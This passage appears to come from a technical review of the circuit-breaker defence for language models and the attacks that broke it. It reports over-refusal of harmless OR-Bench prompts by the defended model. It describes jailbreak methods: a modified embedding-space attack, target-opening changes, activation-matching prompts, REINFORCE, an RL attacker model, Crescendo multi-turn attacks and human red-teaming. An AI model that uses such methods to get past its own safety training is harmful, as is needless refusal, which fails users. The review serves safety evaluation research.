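Zou and colleagues then tested whether the model needs representation rerouting (RR) or whether a probe would be enough. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It can check every token of the answer for signs of harm and replace the answer with a refusal if it finds any. They trained probes on the same data as RR and set the threshold so that probes and RR refused about the same share of harmless requests. Over five tests, the better probe had an average attack success rate of 14.3% on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama 3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for RR. For the embedding-space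 attack on Mistral, however, the success rate was lower with the probe (13.0%) than with RR (15.7%).

Monitoring the model's activations throughout the answer thus gave most of the protection without changing them. However, the comparison favours the probes, because none of the attacks was designed to fool them. A probe is also a separate component, so someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, whereas RR is built into the weights.

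### How far the protection extends across kinds of harm

If circuit breakers depend on training data that covers the harmful outputs, they should work less well against kinds of harm missing from that data. Zou and colleagues tested this by dividing their data into six categories of harm, training a separate version of Llama 3 on each, and measuring each version's attack success rate (ASR) in all six. The table gives these rates in per cent, averaged over six attacks. The third column is the mean over the five categories left out of training.

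| Category used in training | Same category | Other five, mean | Worst of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9 | 9.2 | 20.6 (chemical and biological) |
| Illegal activities | 8.2 | 18.1 | 33.9 (chemical and biological) |
| Misinformation | 0.6 | 19.6 | 41.3 (chemical and biological) |
| Harassment | 0.0 | 25.5 | 43.2 (chemical and biological) |
| Cybercrime | 4.4 | 48.6 | 80.1 (misinformation) |
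| Chemical and biological | 1.6 | 50.8 | 73.3 (misinformation) |

Training on any one category gave strong protection within that category, but protection elsewhere depended on how broad the category was. Training on general harm protected the model fairly well in every category, while training on cybercrime left it vulnerable to four in five misinformation requests. Mistral generalised better. Its worst result was 41.4%, when it was trained on chemical and biological harm and tested on illegal activities.

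These results count against a strong reading of the claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. The models seem to have many partly overlapping representations of harm, and RR disrupts those close to its training examples. If all harmful answers shared one internal state, disrupting it in one category would protect the others about equally well. The full circuit breaker set covers many categories, which may be enough for a benchmark with similar requests, but it offers less assurance against an attacker who can search for activations unlike any in the training data.

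### The limits that Zou and colleagues stated

Zou and colleagues restrict their claims to attacks that try to obtain content the model should never produce. RR would not stop an attacker from making an image model mislabel a picture, because no label is harmful in itself. The researchers also tested only single-turn conversations, so their results don't cover attackers who work towards a harmful answer over several messages.

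In both the preprint and the conference version of the circuit-breaker paper, the caption of the main results table calls the embedding-space attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs". The conference version came out after the re-evaluation but keeps the original success rates for this attack.

The caveat is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Zou and colleagues count embedding-space attacks among the "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities" and cite the low success rates as evidence of robustness. The attack is unrealistic for hosted models, but an attacker can run it on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public. If RR had removed the model's ability to produce harmful output, the strength of the attack would not matter.

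## The July 2024 re-evaluation that reached 100% attack success

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler, both at the Technical University of Munich, re-ran the embedding-space attack on the two models with RR. Schwinn had led the earlier research on soft prompts. They used the code, model weights and evaluation script that Zou and colleagues had released, made three changes to the attack, and described the results in a two-page report.

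### Grounds for doubt

The low success rates made them suspicious because, based on research on image classifiers, they expected an unconstrained attack to always succeed. By this standard, an ASR of 9.6% is a reason to check the optimiser before concluding that the defence works.

The original results for undefended models supported the same conclusion. Without circuit breakers, the attack succeeded on only 80.4% of requests to Llama 3, while prefilling, which supplies the affirmative opening without any optimisation, succeeded on 84.9%. An optimiser that reliably reached its target should do about as well as prefilling, so some of the failures on Llama 3 were probably due to flaws in the attack. Similar failures on the protected model would have made RR look stronger than it was.

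With RR, prefilling instead did worse than the embedding-space attack on both models. An affirmative opening was rarely enough to get a harmful answer from a protected model, so a successful soft prompt also had to influence the text that followed.

### Steps of a fixed size

The original attack used ordinary gradient descent, and Schwinn and Geisler found that its results were very sensitive to the learning rate α. They switched to the signed update from Schwinn's earlier work and kept the original value of α.

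If the gradient's entries are around 0.01, an ordinary step moves each number by about α/100, so 500 steps in the same direction move it by about 5α. Signed descent always moves each number by exactly α, so it covers that distance in five steps. If the entries are around 100, an ordinary step moves each number by about 100α and may overshoot a good solution. A protected model's gradients may differ in scale from an undefended model's, so an attacker who tunes α on the undefended model and reuses it on the protected one can get stuck and mistake this for robustness.

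Schwinn and Geisler left α unchanged, but in effect they changed the step size as well as the optimiser. If the gradient entries are 0.01, for example, the same α gives signed steps a hundred times as long as ordinary ones. They could say that they had not tuned the attack because they had kept α fixed, but a careful search over α might have improved the original attack too.

### A starting text with meaning

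The optimiser needs initial values for its free vectors, and Zou and colleagues used the embeddings of a row of identical filler letters. Schwinn and Geisler noticed that the protected models would write the affirmative target correctly and then continue with more filler letters. The optimisation had met its objective without producing a useful answer.

This kind of failure can occur because language models readily continue a repeated pattern in their input, and the attack stops as soon as the target is probable enough. If the vectors have not moved far by then, they may still affect the model much as the filler did. Schwinn and Geisler replaced the filler with a short passage of ordinary English, worded as an instruction to the model. They used the first passage they tried and did not try to improve it.

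Their observation helps show whether the optimiser had failed to produce the opening or RR had interrupted the answer, which the original success rates left open. In the outputs they describe, the optimiser did get the model to produce the opening. After that, the filler may have derailed a model that would otherwise have given a harmful answer, or RR may have blocked the harmful answer and left the model with nothing to continue except the pattern in its input. The higher success rate with the new starting text favours the first explanation, since RR was still in place. It does not rule out the second, because a different starting text may also lead to activations that RR's training did not cover.

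The new text also complicates the comparison because its wording encourages the model to comply. It could work as a jailbreak without any optimisation, and Schwinn and Geisler report no test of the text alone. The text alone would probably have achieved little, since human-written jailbreaks had rarely worked on either model with RR. But it means the optimiser starts from vectors that already push the model towards an answer.

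### Twenty outputs per request

The original attack produced one response per request, after the optimisation had stopped. Schwinn and Geisler kept the stopping rule but also had the model respond at regular intervals during the optimisation, collecting 20 responses per request. They counted a request as broken if the judge flagged any of the 20. They found that this was sufficient and took less computation than restarting the attack several times from random points.

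Schwinn's group had already found on Llama 2 that sampling responses during the optimisation, not just at the end, raises the attack success rate, because the soft prompt that makes the opening most probable may not lead to the most harmful continuation.

### What each change contributed

The report gives results for the original attack, for the attack with the first two changes, and for the attack with all three.

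| Attack | Mistral 7B + RR | Llama 3 8B + RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed steps and new starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Signed steps, new starting text and 20 outputs | 100% | 100% |

Signed steps and the new starting text together raised attack success by about 42 percentage points on each model, without extra compute. Collecting 20 outputs added another 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3, so roughly half of the total rise came from collecting more outputs rather than from a better attack.

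Schwinn and Geisler did not test signed steps and the starting text separately, so it is unclear from these figures which mattered more. The observation about filler letters suggests the starting text mattered a good deal, because a better optimiser would only have produced the same opening sooner. They also did not run the original attack with 20 outputs, which would have shown how much of the final 100% success rate needed a better attack.

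### Gradient masking as a possible explanation

RR may also have made the gradients less useful to the original optimiser, a problem known as gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons why a defence first appears effective and then breaks, and defines it as a gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest successful attack. Zou and colleagues report two details that could produce something similar. They applied the rerouting loss to the harmful request as well as to the answer, and they found that activation vectors often became much longer once the circuit breaker took effect. These models rescale their activations to a standard size before using them, so a given change to a long vector has less effect on the output, and the gradient that reaches the input is smaller. Ordinary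 gradient descent would then become very slow, while signed steps would keep their length. There was also a known warning sign of masking. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), attacks that use gradients should outperform attacks that don't, but on Mistral with RR the text-only attack PAIR had done better than the embedding-space attack. However, a badly chosen learning rate would cause the same pattern, and the embedding-space attack already underperformed on Llama 3 without RR. The success of the signed attack suggests that the gradient's signs were still informative, so if RR masked anything, it was mainly the gradient's size. Comparing gradients with and without RR would settle the question, but Schwinn and Geisler don't report this comparison.

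### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

With 20 outputs per request, the formula for repeated attempts becomes 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the chance that a single output succeeds. This gives a rough idea of what the original attack might have achieved with 20 outputs. For Llama 3 with RR, the ASR would rise from 9.6% to about 87% (1 − 0.904²⁰ ≈ 0.87) without any improvement to the attack. For Mistral, it would rise from 15.7% to about 97%.

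These figures are too high, because they assume the attempts are independent and every request is equally difficult. In the re-evaluation, all 20 outputs for a request came from one optimisation run. Each soft prompt differed only slightly from the one before, so when one failed, the next was likely to fail too. Requests also vary in difficulty. Suppose the original attack worked 48% of the time on a fifth of the requests and never on the others. Its average would still be 9.6%, but 20 attempts would raise the ASR only to 20%. The real figure for the original attack with 20 outputs could therefore be almost anywhere between 10% and 87%.

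The final 100% is informative even though it depends on repetition. It shows that RR did not reliably protect the 48.3% of requests left unbroken when the ASR was 51.7%, because more outputs would not have broken them if it had. If a request has a 5% chance of success per output, 20 independent outputs all fail 36% of the time. At 20% per output, they all fail about 1% of the time, which would still leave about two requests unbroken in a set of 200. To break all of them, the attack must have had a substantial chance per output on nearly every request, unless the judge wrongly counted some failures as successes.

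### How judge errors accumulate

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm, just as they raise the chance of a real success. If the judge flags a harmless output as harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − f)²⁰. If f were 5%, a model that never wrote anything harmful would have a measured ASR of 64%. If f were 1%, the measured ASR would be 18%.

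Schwinn and Geisler used the HarmBench classifier, as the original evaluation had, and checked some of its decisions by hand. They found one false positive among 20 randomly chosen outputs, and several other outputs for that request were harmful. They also read 20 outputs that the classifier had judged harmless and found three harmful. They concluded that the classifier had probably not overestimated the attack success rate.

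The conclusion is sounder for single outputs than for sets of 20. With one output per request, missed successes offset false alarms, and in this small sample the classifier missed successes more often than it raised false alarms. When one flagged output out of 20 is enough, a missed success rarely matters, because the classifier will probably catch another harmful output for the same request, but a single false alarm can still make an unbroken request count as broken. The sample is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely, since one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 25% at the 95% confidence level.

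The effect of false alarms depends on how many outputs were flagged per request. If 5% of flagged outputs are false alarms, a request with one flagged output has a 5% chance of not having been broken. With three flagged outputs, that chance falls to about one in 8,000, if the errors are independent. Schwinn and Geisler don't report these counts. The single-output ASR was above 50%, so a typical request probably had several flagged outputs, unless the intermediate soft prompts worked much less well than the final ones. False alarms are more likely to have decided the result for the hardest requests, and could account for the difference between, say, 97% and 100%.

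*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a later audit co-written by Schwinn, gives more reason for caution about such counts. It compared four automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with more than 6,000 human labels of outputs from attacked models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests.

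The audit understates how well the judges would do in ordinary use, because the human labellers saw only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That left few of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The more relevant result here concerns repeated sampling. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest measured ASR in one comparison but the lowest after correction for false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. It did not test embedding-space attacks or circuit breakers, but it warns that the incoherent text from circuit-breaker models may make judges even less reliable.

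### Tests by other researchers

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the public Llama 3 model with RR as a baseline for their own defence. They attacked it with a variant of the original embedding-space attack, using six settings on each of 41 requests. They scored the outputs with the HarmBench classifier and a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT that rates harmfulness on a continuous scale. The table compares the model with and without RR.

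| Measure | Llama 3 | Llama 3 + RR |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, average of the six settings | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| HarmBench classifier, best of the six settings for each request | 100% | 90.2% |
| StrongREJECT, best of the six settings for each request | 90.2% | 29.3% |

The HarmBench figures support the re-evaluation. The ASR against RR ranged from 27% to 54% across the six settings, all above the original 9.6%, so the choice of a single setting could roughly double the measured ASR. Counting a request as successful if any setting worked raised the ASR to 90.2%, close to the 95% that the formula predicts for six independent attempts with a 38.7% success rate. Changing the setting therefore worked almost like making a fresh attempt, and a request that failed under one setting usually succeeded under another.

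By StrongREJECT's scores, the attack broke 12 of the 41 requests on the protected model, compared with 37 by the HarmBench classifier. Simko and colleagues think that the HarmBench classifier tends to base its classification on the first few tokens of an answer, even when the rest is incoherent. They give an example of a practically harmless output that it classified as harmful. This weakness is a particular problem for tests of RR, because a protected model under attack often writes an affirmative opening and then produces nonsense.

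The manual checks suggest that the 100% is not mostly an artefact of the judge. Schwinn and Geisler found one false positive in 20. If the HarmBench classifier had been as wrong about their outputs as StrongREJECT implies it was about those of Simko and colleagues, around two thirds of the successes would have been false. Schwinn and Geisler also used a different attack and had chosen a new starting text to remove one kind of degenerate output. StrongREJECT can make mistakes too, as the high error rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* show. Still, the gap between the two judges is much larger than any plausible sampling error, and scoring the 2024 outputs with a second judge would have made the result more convincing.

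A more direct replication, Nafis's undated, self-published report *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, is harder to interpret. Nafis ran both versions of the attack on Mistral with RR. The original version reached 18.3%, close to the published 15.7%. The modified version, with signed steps, a meaningful starting text and 20 responses per request, reached 52.8%. Nafis also doubled the optimisation steps and used a stricter stopping rule, which should, if anything, have strengthened the attack.

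The report does not make clear what the 52.8% is a percentage of. If it is the share of all outputs that the judge flagged, it is close to the 57.2% that Schwinn and Geisler measured with one output per request. If it is the share of requests with at least one flagged output, it contradicts their 100%. Nafis also checked the judge by hand and found a higher error rate under the modified attack (40 in 250 cases) than under the original (3 in 50), but does not say whether the errors were false positives or false negatives.

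*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports separate experiments in which a single universal soft prompt achieved a 95% success rate against a circuit-breaker model.

These tests show that the original figures of 9.6% and 15.7% greatly underestimate how often an attacker with the weights can succeed. The exact figure of 100% is less certain because it rests on one small team's runs and one judge.

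### How far the result reaches

Schwinn and Geisler tested only the two text models that Zou and colleagues had made public. They did not attack Cygnet or the versions of RR for images and AI agents, so it remains unknown how well these models resist the modified attack.

Schwinn and Geisler also ran the attack on three models without circuit breakers, Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and again reached 100% on each. They present this as evidence that the vulnerability is not specific to circuit breakers. It also means that the attack was not closely tailored to RR. Signed steps, a sensible starting text and repeated sampling would improve an embedding-space attack on almost any language model, and none of them exploits how RR works. An attacker who also optimised against the rerouted activations might succeed with fewer outputs. Schwinn and Geisler expected more steps, more outputs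 or some tuning to make the attack more efficient.

But a success rate of 100% everywhere doesn't show how much harder RR makes the attack. If an attacker needed two outputs per request on an undefended model and fifteen on a protected one, both would have an ASR of 100% after 20 outputs. To measure the difference, Schwinn and Geisler would have had to compare the steps, outputs or seconds needed on the same model with and without RR, but none of their three comparison models is the unprotected counterpart of either model with RR.

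The figures from Simko and colleagues partly fill this gap, because they attacked Llama 3 with and without RR using the same settings. RR halved the average ASR of a single setting, from 77.3% to 38.7%. It also lowered the average StrongREJECT harmfulness score of the best output for each request from 82 out of 100 to 31. RR therefore still had a considerable effect against this attack, particularly on the quality of the answers. However, overcoming RR may take little computing time. In earlier experiments on other models, an embedding-space attack took between one and two seconds on average. Even an attack ten times as long would take under half a minute per request, plus the time to generate the outputs.

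Schwinn and Geisler recommend embedding-space attacks as a sanity check, even for models whose weights are secret. If an unconstrained attack on the input vectors often fails, researchers should look for mistakes in the attack before reporting the result as robustness. A low ASR from such an attack is weak evidence of how other attacks would perform until someone has shown that the optimiser works properly, for example by running it on the same model without the defence. Zou and colleagues had run this check, and the 80.4% ASR on undefended Llama 3 was a warning that their optimiser might not be working properly.

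Schwinn and Geisler thank Zou and colleagues for releasing their code and models and for helping with the evaluation, but Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The conference version of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, from December 2024, keeps the original success rates and does not seem to cite the re-evaluation.

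## Whether text-only attacks also defeat circuit breakers

The 100% attack success rate reported in July 2024 was for soft prompts, so it does not show that text prompts can also defeat circuit breakers.

Some researchers used the model's weights to search for a prompt, then submitted it as ordinary text. A prompt found this way should also work on a hosted copy with the same weights. Other researchers only exchanged messages with the model, as a customer would.

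### Changing what the attack aims for

In July 2024, a few days after Gray Swan AI released the code and models for circuit breakers, T. Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar of Confirm Labs posted brief tests titled *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. They objected that the original evaluation had relied on attacks that aim for one kind of affirmative target. This is true of GCG and the embedding-space attack, but not of the human-written jailbreaks. When they aimed instead for the first item of a numbered list of instructions, they got a harmful answer from Llama 3 with RR. They called this a moderate vulnerability.

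Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain in *FLRT* why an attack's target wording matters so much. For one harmful request, Llama 3 8B without RR assigned a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to "Here" as the first word of its answer, and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to "Sure". "Here" was about 500 million times as likely, so its loss was lower by about 20 before any optimisation. An attack that targets "Sure" may use most of its optimisation just to produce an opening that the model rarely uses.

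One reader objected that the two had chosen and tested the target opening on the same single request. The reader also thought that developers could easily train a model to resist such openings. Thompson, replying as tbenthompson, wrote that the successful opening was only the fourth he had tried, and that he knew of no model that resisted the whole range of possible openings. Another reader argued that a single failure is informative because a defence should be judged by its worst case. The first reader partly agreed, but wanted to know how much extra work RR causes an attacker, and would count needing four times as many runs per success as a very strong result for circuit breakers.

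Both sides have a point because they are assessing different claims. One successful attack refutes the claim that RR stops every attack, but it provides almost no evidence of how often attacks succeed or how much effort they take.

Thompson and Sklar's other attack uses the model's internal activations to choose the prompt. They fine-tune a copy of the model until it complies with harmful requests, then search for a prompt that makes the original model's activations resemble the copy's while both process the same harmful answer. In *FLRT*, the search minimises the average squared distance between the two sets of activations at layer 20, one of the two layers where Zou and colleagues computed the rerouting loss. The chosen prompt is, in effect, one that undoes the rerouting. The attacker needs the weights for the search, but the result is an ordinary prompt.

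*Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that this attack easily broke the RR model, even when the prompt had to be fluent text. Thompson and Sklar measured an ASR of 93.5% on Llama 3 8B without RR, and each attack on models of about that size cost less than a dollar. For RR, *FLRT* mentions only initial experiments in which the model was not robust, so these results don't show how much RR reduced the success rate.

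### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can resist more attacks by refusing more often, so Thompson and Sklar also tested the RR model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The refusal rate rose from 4% without RR to 38.5% with it. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller increase on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When a reader asked about the difference, Thompson ran five models on both datasets.

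| Model | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 8B + RR | 38.5% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The WildChat sample had 200 prompts, so the increase from 5.5% to 9% amounts to seven more refusals and could be due to chance. Thompson read the prompts that at least one model had refused and found that most of the refusals had little to do with harm. For example, the Claude models often declined to write about copyrighted characters, and the automated judge sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. OR-Bench is a better test of whether a model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones, but it exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use because its prompts are meant to provoke refusals.

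Thompson suspected that RR had made the model react to particular words instead of the whole request. When he asked it to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law", it refused. Another reader pointed out that the model also correctly refuses harmful requests that contain no suspicious words or are in French, so it can't depend on keywords alone.

These refusals weaken the robustness claim, since part of the drop in attack success rate may come from the model becoming more "jumpy", as Thompson put it. Extra refusals can't explain the whole drop, though, because representation rerouting also blocked most prefilling attacks, which get past the initial refusal. Thompson still called circuit breakers a major step forward.

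### Rewarding harmful answers instead of a fixed opening

An attack can also do without a fixed target. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, built such an attack. Its first author, Simon Geisler, had also co-written the July 2024 re-evaluation. The attack collects several possible answers to the current prompt, most of them written by the model itself, and has a judge score each for harmfulness. It then looks for changes to the prompt that make the more harmful answers likelier and the others less likely. In simplified form, it follows the gradient

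Σ [ R(yᵢ) − R̄₋ᵢ ] · ∇ log P(yᵢ | x)

where x is the prompt, yᵢ one of the answers, R(yᵢ) its score between 0 and 1, and R̄₋ᵢ the average score of the other answers. If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The attack thus pursues whatever harmful answer the model is most ready to give, even if it begins quite differently from the usual affirmative target.

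Geisler and colleagues built this objective into GCG and kept the usual 20-token suffix. They tested it on 200 HarmBench requests, with one run and one scored answer per request.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B + RR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with a fixed affirmative target | 35% | 2% |
| GCG with the REINFORCE objective | 73% | 23% |

With the fixed target, the ASR of 2% is close to the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG. The original figure was therefore accurate for that attack, but it did not hold for attacks with a better objective.

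The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 2% to 50%, but the rise from 2% to 23% is the like-for-like comparison. To get the 50% figure, Geisler and colleagues started the search from harmful answers they had already obtained from Llama 3 without RR, and counted only the requests for which they had such an answer. If these were the 73% on which REINFORCE succeeded against the unprotected model, the attack succeeded on about 37% of all 200 requests.

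With openings from AdvPrefix, a method that selects target openings to suit the model, the ordinary objective reached 14% on the RR model and REINFORCE reached 50%. These results support the Confirm Labs finding with more than a single example. They also suggest that a better opening alone gets past RR only in a minority of cases.

The experiment used the HarmBench classifier both to guide the search and to score the final answers, which is a weakness because an optimiser that maximises a judge's score can exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues checked randomly chosen examples and saw no systematic problem, but scoring the final answers with a different judge would have been a stronger check.

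### An attacker that learns from its attempts

Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench without using the defended model's gradients. Their attacker is a language model without safety training. In each of five rounds, it writes a prompt, sees the defended model's answer and a score, and uses them to try to improve the next prompt. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions per request, 160 prompts in total, and used reinforcement learning to update the attacker's weights across sessions. They also gave the attacker the methodology section of the defence's paper.

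This attacker had access that an ordinary user may lack. Its score combined the HarmBench classifier's rating with the probability that the defended model gave to a harmful target text. A user of a hosted model can compute that probability only if the provider returns scores for possible next tokens.

Reinforcement learning is especially good at exploiting a faulty score. Against a different defence, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but was not a meaningful attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the 100% success rate.

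Their explanation of the result is less convincing. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on examples of known attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't generalise to new attacks. But RR's training data contained no attack prompts. A better explanation is that the harmful answers in that data didn't cover all the internal states from which the model can write something harmful.

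The gap between 23% for REINFORCE and 100% here is partly due to the number of attempts, and probably also to the kind of text used. GCG changes single tokens in a short suffix, while a language model can rewrite the whole request, change its context or invent a reason for asking. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work with text directly. If they are right, GCG's low ASR against RR was due more to GCG's own weaknesses than to the limits of text-only attacks.

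### Attacks over several messages

Zou and colleagues stated that they had tested only single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested Llama 3 with and without RR against Crescendo. This attack begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, often by referring to the model's earlier answers. It requires only a chat window.

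The Microsoft researchers chose ten harmful goals and ran 20 automated attacks for each goal on each model. One language model wrote the messages and another judged the answers. Each attack could last up to ten turns and go back to try a different message up to ten times. The judge scored 54.2% of the attacks on the RR model as successful. The rates for Llama 3 without RR were only slightly higher.

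Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast the 54.2% with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues measured across single-turn attacks. The two measurements used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so the contrast probably overstates the effect of multiple turns. The comparison with unprotected Llama 3 is fairer because it used the same attack and judge, and it suggests that RR gave little protection against Crescendo.

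The automated scores are not very reliable either. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success, so they ran five attacks on the RR model by hand and confirmed that each met their criteria. This shows that Crescendo can defeat RR, but exactly how often it does so remains uncertain.

To investigate why, they trained a small classifier on RR's own training data to tell, from the activations at layer 20, whether a token came from a harmful or a harmless example. It was right 99.9% of the time on new single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful answer in each of these five conversations, varying how much of the earlier conversation they included in the model's context. The more they included, the fewer tokens the classifier labelled harmful, although the answer stayed the same. The number usually fell sharply as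 soon as they included one earlier exchange.

This is direct evidence against the assumption that a harmful answer has a similar internal representation however the attacker obtains it. The evidence comes from only five conversations, and the classifier was not trained on long conversations, so it may simply be less accurate on them. But RR's harmful training examples were also short single exchanges, so the defence may fail on long conversations for the same reason.

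The attack may not need several turns. When the researchers pasted a whole conversation into one message, the activations hardly changed and the attack generally still worked. This suggests that the preceding text matters more than the exchange of messages. The single-message version is impractical as a jailbreak, however, because the attacker has to supply the model's earlier answers.

People can do the same without automation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers (people who test models by attacking them) try to obtain 240 HarmBench behaviours from four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people attempted each behaviour for at most 30 minutes each, using a chat interface that did not allow prefilling. Human reviewers and then a GPT-4o classifier checked the apparent successes.

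The human red teamers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of the behaviours, whereas no text attack in the original evaluation had succeeded against it. They had less success against RR, but still succeeded on at least 19.6 percentage points more behaviours than six automated attacks combined. Cygnet had done better than RR against automated attacks, so the human results reversed the ranking. A low automated ASR is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model resists human attackers.

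Li and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated rates too closely, because the people had several turns, could choose between three sampling temperatures, and had a time limit instead of a computing budget. Having several turns seemed to help, since about 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations used more than one. The Cygnet result is especially relevant to hosted models because Cygnet's weights are not public, so the red teamers could attack it only by sending text.

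### Whether the answers are usable

As in the embedding-space tests, a judge may count the nonsense an RR model produces as a harmful answer. Lenient scoring is a general problem in jailbreak research. *Activation Surgery* (2026) notes that many studies count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is vague or incomplete.

Geisler and colleagues report such damage in the RR model, which often began to stutter late in its answers. They guided their search with at most 128 tokens of each answer but scored up to 512, and the ASR on the RR model was 21% at 128 tokens and 23% at 512. The judge evidently did not penalise the stuttering. That may be reasonable if the harmful content came first, but the later steps in a long set of instructions may be the ones that matter.

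In the study by Li and colleagues, RR often gave the red teamers gibberish. One wrote that a single gibberish answer spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again. Another found that RR was much more sensitive to the model's own answers than ordinary models are, and so had to plan the model's answers as well as their own prompts. Several had more success when they kept certain trigger words out of the conversation, which fits Thompson's suspicion about keywords.

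These comments show that RR interrupts answers much as Zou and colleagues intended, but also that people learned to work around it. Li and colleagues did not count gibberish as success. If a red teamer considered an answer only partly successful, a second person started again from scratch. A full success still had to pass a human reviewer and the classifier. The checks by Nasr and colleagues and the five manual Crescendo attacks also suggest that some successful answers were not gibberish. Degraded text probably inflates some of the automated figures, particularly those for REINFORCE, but it can't explain all the successes.

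These checks establish that an answer does what the request asked, but not that its content is correct. Most of the red teamers had no specialist training in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity, so they could have accepted instructions that would fail in practice. The reader who criticised the Confirm Labs post similarly warned that apparent jailbreaks often fail on requests that need detailed technical knowledge.

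### Raising the cost of an attack

RR does not stop text-only attackers. People, automated conversations and a trained attacker model have all obtained harmful answers from protected models without using gradients. It is more plausible that RR makes attacks take more effort, but how much more depends on the attack.

Geisler and colleagues' results suggest that, if every run had the same independent chance of success, an attacker using GCG with a fixed target would need roughly three runs per success on Llama 3 and 50 on the RR model, or about 17 times as many. With REINFORCE, the attacker would need about 1.4 and 4.3 runs, or about three times as many on the RR model. In practice, some requests are harder than others, and repeated runs might never succeed on the hardest. In tests on models without RR, each REINFORCE step also took 9.4 times as long on average as an ordinary GCG step, so needing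 fewer runs does not necessarily make the attack faster.

RR seems to have made Crescendo attacks only slightly harder, since their success rates with and without it were close. For a reader who wants a defence to force four times as many runs, RR does very well against ordinary GCG, falls slightly short against REINFORCE and fails against Crescendo. RR protects less as attacks depend less on a fixed opening and an odd-looking suffix.

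The other two studies provide less information about how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues state that they set out to learn whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and they had large computing resources. Li and colleagues report that a successful human attack took an average of 13.9 minutes on RR and 16.5 minutes on Cygnet. These averages exclude time spent on failed attempts, and the study included no unprotected model, so it can't show how much of the time was due to RR.

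Making an attack take even slightly more effort can help a company that hosts a model. An attacker who needs 160 prompts, or who repeatedly drives the model into gibberish, gives the company more chances to notice and close the account. Li and colleagues set no limit on the number of messages within the 30 minutes, and suggest exploring such limits in future defences.

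## Later defences measured under embedding attacks

Embedding-space attacks take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, so researchers have used them both to train and to test new defences. Reported success rates range from under 5% to nearly 100%, and much of that variation comes from the limits each study placed on the attacker.

### Training against small perturbations

Adversarial training with text attacks takes a lot of compute. Training R2D2 against GCG required about 166 million passes through the network. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced GCG with an embedding-space attack, and two versions of their method needed 234,000 and 553,000 passes. Schwinn co-wrote the paper, which came out in May 2024, shortly before the circuit-breaker paper.

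At each training step, the attack adds a small vector to every token embedding of a harmful request and adjusts these vectors ten times to make a harmful answer more likely. Each perturbed embedding must stay within a distance ε of the original. For the seven-billion-weight models, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding. Training then updates the weights while the perturbation δ is in place. Leaving out the weights on the three terms, one version minimises

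L = − ln P(y | x + δ) + ln P(ŷ | x + δ) − ln P(u | z)

where x is the harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ the harmful answer. The last term preserves ordinary abilities by training the model to give a useful answer u to a harmless request z. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives the speed of the embedding search as the reason for training this way.

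Xhonneux and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this training also protects against text attacks. It often did, although they tested only 40 requests. On Mistral 7B, GCG's ASR fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies they calculated this from only four models.

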